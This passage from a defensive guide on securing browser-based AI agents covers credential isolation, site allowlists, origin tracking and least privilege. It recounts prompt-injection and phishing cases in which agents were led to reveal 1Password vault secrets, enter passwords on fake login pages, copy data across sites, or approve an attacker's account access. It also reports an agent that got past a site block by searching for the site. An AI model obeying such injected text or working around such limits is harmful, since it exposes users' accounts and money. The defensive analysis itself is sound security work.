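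Fable 5.1's browser results show the same clustering. If its 2.64% rate had applied equally to every attempt, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 10 did. The formula therefore overstates the risk to a user who meets the same few attacks repeatedly. Clustering also helps attackers, because a page that works once can work on many people. Anthropic makes this point about email, where an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

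Here n is the number of times the model is exposed to hostile text, not the number of pages visited. Khodayari and colleagues found few injections on public pages, so a person browsing them may rarely encounter one. The attacker has more control over n in the invoice task, because anyone who can write in the message field can post a new injection attempt with every invoice.

None of the 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5.1 in auto mode succeeded, but the true success rate may not be zero. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate would be about 0.27%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 24% chance of at least one success in 100 exposures. The true rate could be higher than this bound because attempts within a scenario resemble each other. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test.

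### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Engineers have dealt with similar problems elsewhere by designing systems that keep instructions separate from data. A processor can mark part of its memory as data and block anything stored there from running. A database can receive a command separately from the values a visitor typed, so it never treats them as part of the command. Neither protection depends on judging what the text means. A language model has no equivalent, because it processes trusted and untrusted text together in one stream. If that remains true, training can make failures rarer but can't rule them out.

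The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) republished: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Test results since then show that developers can greatly reduce how often these attacks succeed. The results do not guarantee security, however, because each low rate applies only to a particular set of attacks.

OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams, which persist although people and companies defend against them. But it argues that security does not require perfection, because if a vendor finds new attacks before criminals do and blocks them quickly, attacks become more expensive and fewer users are harmed.

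The reply is reasonable, but OpenAI offered no measurements of harm to users before and after its updates. The reply also depends on vendors responding, and according to LayerX only one of six fixed the reported problem. Vendors may not agree that a successful injection is a fault. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that succeeded up to 80% of the time, and Anthropic said the agent was working as designed.

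Someone comparing prices on public pages, with no accounts signed in, might lose little if an attack occasionally succeeds. In the invoice task, a single successful attack could misdirect a payment, so the bookkeeper needs limits that still apply when the model follows hostile text.

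## How can an agent log in without handling the user's passwords?

An agent can use an account without access to its password if something other than the model fills in the login form. The user can type the password, a password manager can enter it, or the harness can insert it at the last moment. Keeping passwords, codes and tokens out of the model's reach is called credential isolation. It protects these credentials even when an injection succeeds, because the model can't reveal what it never received. It offers much less protection once the agent is signed in.

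### What a thief could do with each secret

Logging in can involve several secrets. The lifetimes below are typical, and each website sets its own.

| Secret | What a thief could do with it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Sign in from any device, unless the site also asks for a code; try the same password on other sites | Until the user changes it |
| One-time code | Complete one login or confirm one action, usually together with the password | From 30 seconds to several minutes |
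| Passkey | Sign in as the user, if the thief can extract the key from the device or password manager | Until the user removes it from the account |
| Session cookie | Act as the user with no password or code | Until it expires or the site cancels it, which may take minutes or months |
| Access token | Use the functions the token permits, usually through an interface meant for programs | Often about an hour, though some last much longer |

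A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces the password. The user's device uses it to sign a one-off challenge from the website, so the website never receives the key. The signature is valid only for the site the passkey belongs to, so a fake site can't reuse it. Google describes passkeys as phishing-resistant for this reason. However, the website still issues a session cookie after a passkey login, and a thief can use that cookie like any other.

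A password included in the agent's instructions stays exposed after the login is finished. Wang and colleagues note that credentials an agent handles on one site can remain in its interaction history, and the agent may later enter them on another site. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to enter credentials only in the browser, never in the chat.

### Working logged out

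The simplest arrangement is to keep the agent logged out of all accounts. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the user's existing cookies. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into ChatGPT, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. At launch, ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine, could open only public pages, and a task stopped if a site required the user to sign in, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

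This is enough for checking whether a restaurant has a free table, but not for the invoice task, which needs three accounts. As a compromise, the bookkeeper could use a separate browser profile signed in only to the two portals and the accounting application. Anthropic similarly recommends using Claude in Chrome in a profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking and healthcare.

### Signing in by hand

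The agent can also stop at the login page and wait for the user to log in. ChatGPT's agent asks the user to take over its virtual browser, and OpenAI says it captures no screenshots while the user is in control.

Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a dedicated sign-in form to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser on 25 August 2026. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* says that a review model first checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing, and that ChatGPT then pauses while the user types the credentials into the form, which sends them directly to the cloud browser without showing them to the model. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI says it does not store the credentials, but the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's computer. The review model can miss phishing sites, so the user should still read the site's address before typing.

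Pausing the agent matters because some agents can read a password even when the field shows only dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked agents what a user had typed into such a field. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read it. Comet and Gemini in Chrome could read ordinary text boxes but not masked ones, and the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox could read neither. According to Claude's output, it used a tool that reads the page's underlying structure, where the characters are available as plain text. The products may have changed since those tests early in the year, but anyone typing a password in a tab that an agent can read should pause the agent first and submit the form before letting it resume.

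### Letting a password manager fill the form

Chrome's Gemini agent can ask the user for permission to sign in through Google Password Manager, which doesn't share the password with the model. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, and each site stays on the list until the user deletes it. An agent that is misled later could therefore probably open a new session on one of those sites without asking again. Google has extended the arrangement to its Gemini Spark agent, which can use Chrome's signed-in accounts and saved passwords if the user permits it, according to Digital Trends.

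1Password for Claude asks for the user's approval more often. According to 1Password, the process begins with a one-time pairing, in which its desktop app checks that the program making the request is Anthropic's signed application. Each agent session then receives its own cryptographic keys. When Claude reaches a login page, it sends 1Password a description of the login it needs. The desktop app shows the user the request and the matching saved logins, and the user approves one, chooses another or refuses.

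After approval, the login travels encrypted to 1Password's browser extension. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks whether the submission went through. If the submission failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes reading. Claude receives the login's title, username and saved websites, and whether the attempt worked. The extension keeps the approved login in memory until the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass, whichever comes first.

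1Password's extension also removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab Claude controls, so Claude can't click them to reach other logins. The arrangement depends on Anthropic's software to stop reading at the right moment. This matters because Claude's extension could read masked fields earlier in the year. 1Password accepts that it must trust the paired application to report its sessions accurately, but a compromised application would still need the user's approval for every release.

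The feature also requires a Mac and does not support passkeys, the login method that best resists phishing. Buttons that sign in through another account, such as a Google account, may not work either.

1Password offers a similar service for developers who run agents on Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers in the cloud. The user approves each request on a phone or computer, and 1Password inserts the login into the remote browser. Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* says the service also fills in one-time codes and keeps credentials out of Browserbase's logs.

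### Placeholders and brokers

Developers who build their own agents can have the harness swap in the password for a placeholder. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) credits the Browser Use framework with introducing this method. The developer gives the harness a table that matches names to secret values, and the model receives only the names. To log in, the model proposes typing a name such as "portal_password" into a field, and the harness types the real password instead.

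The model still chooses where to type the placeholder. It could type it into a search box by mistake, or into an attacker's form if it has been hijacked, so the harness has to check the destination before replacing the placeholder with the password. Mudryi and colleagues bypassed Browser Use's check on permitted domains and showed that credentials could be stolen. They published this in May 2025, so it shows how the method can fail but is weak evidence about the current version. The model may also see the password afterwards if the page displays it or the harness includes form field contents in its next snapshot.

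A safer design gives the model a single command for the whole login. agent-browser's *Security* page describes one such command. The model names a saved login, and the software opens the saved address, finds the login fields and fills them in. Another mode fills in the page that is already open, but first checks that its scheme, host and port match the saved address, and checks again before entering each credential.

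But an address given in the command overrides the saved one. If the model can write the whole command, a hijacked model could give the attacker's site as the address, so the harness should set the address itself. The tool also stores its encrypted logins and, by default, their key in the user's home folder. File permissions keep other users out but would not stop an agent that can run commands as that user.

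An agent can avoid passwords altogether by using a broker, a service that holds a long-lived credential and issues short-lived tokens. The harness sends the broker a request that identifies the agent and its task. If the broker's rules allow the request, it issues a token, which the harness attaches to its calls without showing it to the model. NIST's August blog post recommended narrow, short-lived tokens of this kind. A thief who copied one could use it only until it expired, and only for the functions it covered.

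But a supplier's portal with an ordinary login page won't accept such tokens. The accounting application may well have an API that would let the agent enter the totals without a browser login. OpenAI similarly advises users to prefer a connected app over the cloud browser when the app can do the job.

The arrangements expose different things to the model, the harness, the agent's vendor and the website.

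| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Vendor | Website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged out | No login secrets, unless the task text contains them | Same as the model | The task text and the pages the agent reads | Whatever the agent types |
| User signs in to ChatGPT's cloud browser | No password or code | Passes both to the remote browser | OpenAI's computer handles both and keeps the session | Password and code |
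| Google Password Manager in Chrome | No password | Chrome enters the password | Google supplies both the agent and the password manager | Password |
| 1Password for Claude | Login's title, username and saved websites; success or failure | Same as the model | Same as the model | Password and code |
| Placeholders | The placeholder's name; the real value if a later snapshot includes it | The real value | Same as the model, if the developer runs the harness | The real value |
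| Token from a broker | Nothing, if the harness attaches the token | The token | Nothing, if the developer runs the harness | The token |

### Why the login must match the website's address

A phishing site copies the appearance of a real one and asks visitors to log in. Agents are easy to phish. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that made logging in seem necessary to continue. The pop-up's button led to a fake login page. They then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information on those pages. The attacker did not need to know the task or which model the agent used.

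Browser Use agents running on four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) clicked through to the fake login in 93% of runs on average and entered sensitive information in 86%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 most consistently filled in the form after clicking through, which Guo and colleagues attribute to their persistence in finishing what they start. Every page succeeded against every model at least once within nine attempts.

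With GPT-4o as the model, success varied by framework, ranging from 68% to 89% across Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern and averaging 79%. Guo and colleagues report that warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them, though they give no figures.

These rates probably overstate the risk to someone using a current product with a password manager. The models are older, and the researchers put the made-up secrets in each task's background information, so the model had them ready to type. The study is therefore a good test of what happens when a user pastes credentials into the instructions. Because every run began in a fresh browser, it also shows that working logged out does not protect secrets in the task text.

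A password manager that checks the address would not have entered the login on the fake page, because it compares the page's address with the one saved alongside the login, and a lookalike page has a different address. 1Password fills a login only on websites configured in the saved item. This deterministic check matters more than the approval prompt, because a hijacked agent can describe its request falsely and a busy user may approve it. 1Password treats the agent's description as untrusted and checks the address regardless.

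The software should compare exact origins. Some hosting services put different customers' pages under the same domain, so software that checked only the last part of the host name might fill in a company's password on a stranger's page. If it ignored the scheme, it might send the password over an unencrypted connection.

Users can defeat the check by editing a login's saved address to match the sign-in page, as 1Password's set-up instructions advise when the expected login isn't suggested. That is the right fix when a genuine site has moved its login page, but the expected login also won't be suggested on a phishing site. The user should open the real site independently before changing anything.

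Matching the address also doesn't protect information stored elsewhere, such as a phone number or customer number in the task. If a fake form asks for one, the model can type it in itself. On the genuine site, 1Password notes that any script running on the page can read a submitted password. People who log in themselves face this risk too, because ordinary pages often run scripts from many third parties.

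### When an agent reached the password manager itself

A password manager protects logins poorly if the agent can open it. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet users who had 1Password's extension installed and unlocked. The user asked Comet to deal with a calendar invitation, and hostile text in the invitation led Comet to open the user's vault on 1Password's website, reveal a saved password and send it to the attacker. In a second version, Comet changed the 1Password account's password and sent the attacker the secret key needed to sign in on a new device, which gave the attacker access to the entire vault.

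By default, the unlocked 1Password extension automatically signed the browser in to the vault's website, so the attack didn't have to break 1Password's encryption. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours. Comet had no firm rule against acting on the vault's website. A second factor on the 1Password account would have prevented the takeover, but the agent could still have read individual logins from the unlocked vault.

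Zenity Labs reported the problem to Perplexity and 1Password in November 2025. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made Comet ask for confirmation more often and let companies disable the agent on chosen sites. 1Password added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling, but left the defaults unchanged. According to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*, Zenity confirmed that the attacks no longer worked as of 13 February 2026.

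Anyone who uses a browser agent alongside 1Password should change both settings, because the fix in Comet may not stop a differently worded attack or protect other agents. A company can also block the agent from the password manager's website, since no ordinary task requires a visit.

### What credential isolation leaves exposed

*Mind the Web* (2025) observed that a hijacked agent needs only a signed-in session to do harm, even if it can't read the browser's password store. In the invoice task, an agent that never received the accounting password could still change a supplier's bank details. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts and leaves control of the agent after login to the agent's own safeguards. Preventing such harm requires limits on what a signed-in agent may do.

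A login can also outlast the task that needed it. ChatGPT's agent keeps cookies between sessions, so a login made for one task remains available for the next unless the user signs out or deletes the cookies. Signing out on the website is safer than deleting the cookies because it normally also ends the login session for anyone who has copied the cookie.

One-time codes are meant to stop a thief who has only the password, but many sites send them by email. If the agent can open the user's mailbox, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it fetch the code, as in the demonstration Hossen recounts. Password-reset links usually arrive in the same mailbox, so an attacker who knows the user's email address could request a reset and have the agent pass on the link, even if the password is hidden from the agent.

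Codes generated by an app or a password manager don't pass through the mailbox. 1Password can fill in both the password and the code, which is convenient and keeps both from the model. But this puts both factors in one vault, and a thief who opened it would have everything needed to log in. For an account that can move money, keeping the code on a separate device is safer.

The bookkeeper should therefore stay signed out of the mailbox in the agent's browser profile. If a supplier's portal sends codes only by email, the bookkeeper can read the code in another browser and type it in while the agent is paused.

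## Which websites should an agent be allowed to read and act on?

An agent should be able to reach only the websites its current task requires. The browser or the harness should enforce that limit, because a model can be manipulated into ignoring it. This restriction, called domain scoping, keeps a hijacked agent away from the attacker's own site and from accounts unrelated to the task. It does much less to protect the sites the agent has to use.

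### What agents do to the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent can read and type across the boundary it sets. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this in seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built pages on two domains and put a different fact about a fictional Alice on each page, such as an animal she likes. Some pages contained another page in a frame, and others were open in a second tab. When they asked an agent which animals Alice likes, its answer showed which pages it had read. If an agent failed or refused, they repeated the test at least three times in new chats.

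| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, since an update in late January |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
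| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data across sites, an attacker needs an agent that can read one site's content and write it where the attacker can collect it. The first four agents in the table could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft on Atlas with a simplified injection. They asked the agent to summarise a page that held a frame from another site, and the agent entered the frame's content into a form that sent it to the attacker. The theft also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking content from the page around it.

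The second version is more worrying because a hostile frame needs only an advertising slot on a page that shows private information. The University of Washington compared it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's messages. The first version is harder to carry out because many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside another site's frame, or withhold the user's cookies when they do.

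The researchers found the conditions for theft on Gemini, Claude and Comet, but they did not find an injection that worked. Those agents refused to follow a simple instruction on a page even when the user told them to do what the page asked. These refusals are weak evidence of safety because the researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated attack.

The same access allows an attacker's page to trigger actions on another site. In Claude for Chrome, an instruction in a frame led the agent to alter the surrounding page, though only after the user confirmed the change. Chat memory can also carry information from one site to another. Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined facts from different sites when they answered from past conversations, so a false telephone number on a phishing page could later reappear as the bank's real number. This can happen without any injected instructions if the agent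 has read the page.

Among the more restrictive products, Firefox sent its agent the main page's text, without frames, only when the user clicked a button. Copilot in Edge read other tabs freely but did not seem to detect frames within a page. None of these agents could have done the invoice task, because they could not type into a page.

The tests could not always show whether an agent lacked an ability or its model had declined to use it, and the products have changed since. According to Callahan of Forkast, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks in August on five agentic browsers, including Edge with Copilot. Edge's restrictions early in the year are therefore no assurance about its agent now.

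### Blocklists, allowlists and sets made for each task

A blocklist names the sites an agent may not use and permits everything else. Anthropic, for example, blocks banking sites. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) reports that the block also covers adult and cryptocurrency sites. Chrome instead checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Both approaches protect accounts where a mistake could do serious harm, but they do little to stop stolen data from leaving, because an attacker can register a new domain that no list contains.

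A fixed allowlist permits only the sites it names. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes settings that let administrators list the addresses where Chrome's auto browse feature may or may not act. Google now lets eligible Workspace customers turn the feature on by policy. A fixed list works well for a job that uses the same sites every month, like the invoice task, but poorly for open-ended work such as comparing hotel prices, where nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need.

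Fixed lists also tend to grow. If a company keeps one list for all its employees, the list has to include every site that any of them needs, and an agent fetching invoices could then open the payroll system. Making a separate list for each task avoids this by permitting only the sites that task requires.

In its more cautious mode, Claude in Chrome proposes a plan that names the domains it expects to visit and waits for the user to approve it. Borah reports that in testing, an agent opened a domain outside its approved plan, with no attacker involved. Borah works for a company that sells agent security and gives no details of the test, but the failure is plausible because a plan limits the agent only if the harness checks every navigation against it.

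### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google has published the most detailed design for making these sets automatically. As Parker describes it, the main model, called the planner, proposes origins to use for a task. A separate gating function selects the relevant ones and sorts them into read-only origins, whose content the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The agent can therefore pass what it reads only to read-writable origins.

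Chrome can enforce the reading limit before the model receives anything. If a shopping page has an advertisement in a frame from an unlisted origin, Chrome shows the advertisement to the user but doesn't pass it to the model. This would prevent a frame from attacking the page around it, as one did on Atlas. It would not remove third-party content that scripts write directly into the page, which Iqbal found to be common.

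Like the User Alignment Critic, the gating function receives no page content. When the planner tries to open a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it and starts loading it. This variant also checks the destination when a page moves to a new origin by itself. Pages the user shared can inform the planner's choices, but the planner still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

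A hijacked planner can still propose the attacker's site, and the gating function must then reject it as irrelevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands hostile input. The browser enforces the sets with ordinary code, but a model helps decide what goes into them.

Chrome has a stricter rule for addresses that the model writes itself, using a deterministic check to allow only those that are known and public. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice.

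Google's first release included only part of the design. It tracked only the read-writable set, so it restricted where the agent could act but did not separately restrict what it could read. In University of Washington tests a few weeks later, Gemini read frames from other origins, which is consistent with this partial design.

Google has published little about the sets since then. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" but did not mention a separate read-only set. The source code of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome, contains switches for confirming an agent's visits to new origins with the user or a server. One switch makes the browser ask the server but only log the reply, a common way to try out a rule before enforcing it. Another determines whether the gate compares whole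 sites or exact origins.

These switches show what Google has built or tried, but not which settings customers have. A company that depends on the reading limit should test it with a harmless page in a frame, much as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did. If the company already knows which sites a job needs, a fixed list set by an administrator is easier to verify.

### The sets for the invoice task

Berschadski gives a nearly identical example, in which an agent logs in to several billing platforms, retrieves invoices and reconciles them. Under Chrome's definitions, the bookkeeper's sets would look like this.

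| Origin | May the agent read it? | May the agent act on it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier's portal | Yes | Yes | The agent has to choose a billing period and open the invoices |
| The accounting application | Yes | Yes | The agent enters the totals there |
| A separate site that stores invoice files, if a portal uses one | Yes | No | The agent only needs to read the files |
| A separate login site, if a portal uses one | No | No | The user or a password manager signs in |
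| Advertising and analytics services | No | No | The task does not need them |
| The user's mailbox, bank and password manager | No | No | The task does not need them |

The read-only set offers less protection here than its name suggests. The agent only needs information from the portals, but it has to click to get it, and clicking counts as acting, so all three main sites end up in the writable set. A hijacked agent could not send anything to the attacker's own site or open the bookkeeper's mailbox, but it could still copy figures from the accounting application into the message field on the first portal, or show one supplier's prices to the other.

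Splitting the job into three tasks would prevent most of this. One task would read the first portal and return only the invoice numbers and totals, another would do the same on the second portal, and a third would enter the results in the accounting application. Each would start with an empty history and its own set of origins, so the agent that reads the message field would have no access to the accounting application. The harness should check that each result has the expected format. A false total could still pass that check, so the bookkeeper should compare the totals with the invoices.

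### What an allowlist has to cover

If an allowlist checks only the addresses the model asks to open, the browser can still contact unlisted sites in many other ways. The documentation for agent-browser, the automation tool whose login command appeared earlier, explains how its allowlist handles them.

| Route | Why it matters | How agent-browser treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects | A permitted address can forward the browser to another site | Blocks navigation to unlisted domains |
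| Background requests for images, scripts and data | The address requested can carry data out | Blocks requests to unlisted domains |
| WebSocket and EventSource connections | They stay open after the page has loaded | Replaces the browser functions that open them; calls this "best-effort" |
| Beacons | A page can send these small messages without waiting for a reply | Refuses unlisted destinations |
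| Workers | These scripts run in the background and can make their own requests | Adds a guard, and stops the worker if the page forbids the guard |
| WebRTC, used for video calls | Its set-up traffic bypasses the checks on ordinary requests | Turns it off |

Under the strict definition of an origin, a site's addresses with and without "www" are different origins, and so are its HTTP and HTTPS versions. Listing each one is tedious, so many tools accept a wildcard that covers every subdomain. A wildcard is reasonable if one organisation controls all the subdomains, but on a shared hosting service it also allows other customers' pages.

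Strict allowlists break websites, because most pages load fonts, styles and scripts from other companies' servers. agent-browser uses a single list for everything the browser contacts, so the developer has to add those servers even though the agent rarely needs to read or act on them. It is safer to keep one list for what the browser may load and a shorter one for what the agent may open and use. Chrome's design makes this separation by restricting the agent while leaving the user's view of the page intact.

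agent-browser's allowlist is off by default, and the software rejects an empty list instead of treating it as permission to go anywhere. It also refuses to combine the list with an existing browser profile or a saved session, because pages could run before the controls are in place. A developer who wants the list must therefore have the agent log in afresh, which gives up the convenience of a browser that is already signed in.

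According to the tool's documentation, the list is not an operating-system firewall. An agent that can run its own scripts in a page could restore the socket functions that the tool replaced, so a developer should also prevent the agent from running scripts. Network limits on the machine or container provide a second barrier, outside the browser, against connections that the list misses.

### How lists have failed

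Mudryi and colleagues found that Browser Use version 0.1.44 parsed domains incorrectly, so an address could pass the allowlist check and still lead to a site outside the list. The flaw received a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the next version fixed it. Because the rules for web addresses are complicated, a check can interpret an address differently from the browser and approve a different site from the one that opens. The harness should use the browser's interpretation of the address, then check the origin of the page that loads.

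Anthropic's Chrome extension, by contrast, applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad because it allowed prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. Koi Security found that one of these subdomains hosted a CAPTCHA component made by another company, Arkose Labs. An outdated version was still online, and a flaw in it let an attacker's page run a script on that subdomain. Because the extension trusted the subdomain, it treated text from the script as the user's own request.

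The Hacker News (2026) reported the vulnerability, called ShadowPrompt, in March. If a user visited a hostile page, the attacker could make Claude read files, send email or take an access token for the user's Google account, with no click or permission request. The extension had more than three million users. Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring extensions, demonstrated the attack but did not report any use by criminals.

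Koi Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025, and by 15 January the extension accepted prompts only from the exact origin of claude.ai. Arkose Labs fixed its component on 19 February, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. The extension's list of allowed origins controlled which sites could instruct the agent rather than which sites it could visit, but the same caution applies to both kinds of list, because a wildcard extends trust to everything on every subdomain, including other companies' code and old files that nobody has deleted.

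### Tracking where data came from

An agent limited to a list of permitted sites can still carry private data from one to another. Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often agents move such data to a site where it does not belong. Most of its pages are synthetic. Ten kinds of page hold private information, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five imitate sites where an agent might write: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, the user has the agent do a routine task with private information on one page, then a routine task on another page that contains an injection. They count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the information the attacker wanted.

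All five browsers in the study often failed. The published results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs for Atlas and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had to operate these two by hand, so they tested each pairing of pages only three times. They ran the open-source BrowserOS 100 times per pairing, and with GPT-5.4 its violation rate ranged from 3% to 100%. Attacks through Google Forms worked most reliably, probably because the attacker designs the whole form and the user has asked the agent to fill it in. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the rates are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often current products fail.

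BrowserOS also moved data across origins in every run of a test that involved no attack. The test page included a frame from another site that contained private data, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a box on it. The agent was following the user's literal request, so the 100% rate applies to this setup, not to ordinary browsing. When the agent visited the pages one after another, without an injection, the researchers saw no violations.

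The SOPGuard defence labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent derives something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the labelled items it used and gives the result all of their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses the action, shows the user the origins involved and waits for approval.

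In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in both kinds of test. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many of them as before. Labels from the two stronger models had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Injections written to corrupt the labels raised the violation rate only slightly. SOPGuard compares origins deterministically but relies on a model to assign the labels, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model or a better attack could produce wrong ones.

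The result of zero violations also depends on what counts as a violation. SOPGuard treats a transfer as authorised once the user approves it, so a user who approves without reading could leak the data the attacker wanted.

In the invoice task, SOPGuard would ask for approval every time the agent entered a total, because each total moves from a portal to the accounting application. The request would look the same whether the total came from the supplier's invoice or from a stranger's message beside it, since both have the portal's origin. The bookkeeper would have to check the total itself to tell the difference.

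### Why origin rules are neither sufficient nor necessary

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents, and SOPGuard is one way to do it. Zverev and colleagues object that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

Origin rules are not sufficient because data can leak without leaving its origin. A shop may show a customer's saved details on the same site where it publishes reviews, and an origin rule would not stop an agent from copying those details into a public comment. In the invoice task, the agent could copy a supplier's payment terms from an invoice into the message field on the same portal. Origin rules also don't catch harmful clicks, such as one that approves a payment, because no text crosses between sites.

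Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard with 56 attacks on a network of 28 linked test sites, and between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded, depending on the model. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output whenever it has read hostile text. The figures therefore measure how many of these attacks the rule would permit, and fewer would succeed against a model that resists injections. SOPGuard is also a rival to the researchers' own system, SPIDES, which labels individual parts of a page. But the leak in the comment example does not depend on their test, because the rule permits it by design.

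The policy is not necessary, because much useful work has to cross sites. In the benchmark, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks required crossing sites. For instance, a shopper might have an agent collect laptop specifications from several retailers in a note-taking application. The researchers chose that mix, so the count does not show how common such work is. A strict rule would also block the invoice task altogether.

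## How can an agent be given less power than the user it acts for?

A company can give an agent its own account with fewer permissions than the user's, or have software outside the model check each action against the user's task. Both apply the principle of least privilege, under which an agent has only the powers its current task needs, and only while it needs them. These limits still hold after a prompt injection has misled the model, but the agent can then misuse any power that the task does need.

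### Why least privilege is awkward in a browser

An agent working in a user's signed-in session can normally do everything the user can do on that site. In the invoice task, the agent only needs to enter bills, but it can also change suppliers' bank details, add users and delete records if the bookkeeper's account allows it.

Developers can often limit the power of other kinds of agent by removing a tool, such as the one for sending email. They can't limit a browser agent this way, because it uses the same click command for harmless and harmful actions.

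Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes preliminary tests in which a Browser Use agent was blocked from opening Hacker News directly, so it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A useful limit therefore has to apply to something with a more stable meaning than a click, such as the account's permissions or the request that reaches the website.

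### Why a written policy was not enough

The easiest approach is to tell the model what its task permits. Hossen tried this in the experiment described earlier, in which a note on a page led agents to approve a third party's access to an account or to register an outside address for the account's billing events. A local server served the note and the account from separate origins. An attack counted as successful only if the account's site completed the action.

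All 73 attacks without a defence succeeded. The 53 runs that involved access succeeded even though the approval page displayed a permission with "privileged" in its name. In 10 of those runs, the page also asked the reader to review the details before approving.

Hossen then added a policy to the prompt of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Under this policy, only the user's task could authorise an approval, page text was untrusted, and the agents were to refuse unrelated requests. The agents still approved the attacker's access in 7 of 10 runs. They also failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had asked for.

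The same policy seemed much stronger on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version labeled the note as untrusted in the page's code and used standard consent wording. Real attackers won't label their text, so the first result is the better guide. It comes from only ten runs on one model, so the rate is imprecise (the 95% interval is about 35% to 93%), but it shows that a clear instruction can fail often.

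### The authority envelope

Hossen's alternative has the website check each approval against an "authority envelope", a list of the exact approvals that the user's task names. For an access request, the envelope lists the program seeking access and the account it may use, and for billing events, the address that may receive them.

Software sets the envelope before the agent opens any page. In some runs, Hossen wrote it into the test's configuration alongside the task. In others, a small program extracted it by matching the user's words against fixed patterns. Neither method used page content or the model's output, so hostile text could not add anything to the envelope.

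The server received the envelope at the start of the run. When the agent submitted an approval, the server looked up the pending request in its own records and completed it only if the program and account matched the envelope. It also checked that the permission the agent submitted matched the one the page displayed. For billing events, it compared the submitted address character by character with the authorised address.

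| User's task | Envelope | Request the agent submits | Server's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a page about a billing export | Empty | Access for Billing Export Helper to Billing Workspace | Rejects it |
| Approve Billing Export Helper's access to Billing Workspace | That program and account | The same program and account | Completes it |
| Approve Billing Export Helper's access to Billing Workspace Archive | That program and the archive account | Access to Billing Workspace | Rejects it |
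| Complete any pending setup tasks | Empty | Registration of an address given on the page | Rejects it |
| Register a stated address for billing events | That address | The same address | Completes it |

In the fourth task, the user delegated the setup work without naming an address, so under this rule the server would reject even a legitimate one. The user would have to restate the task with the address in it.

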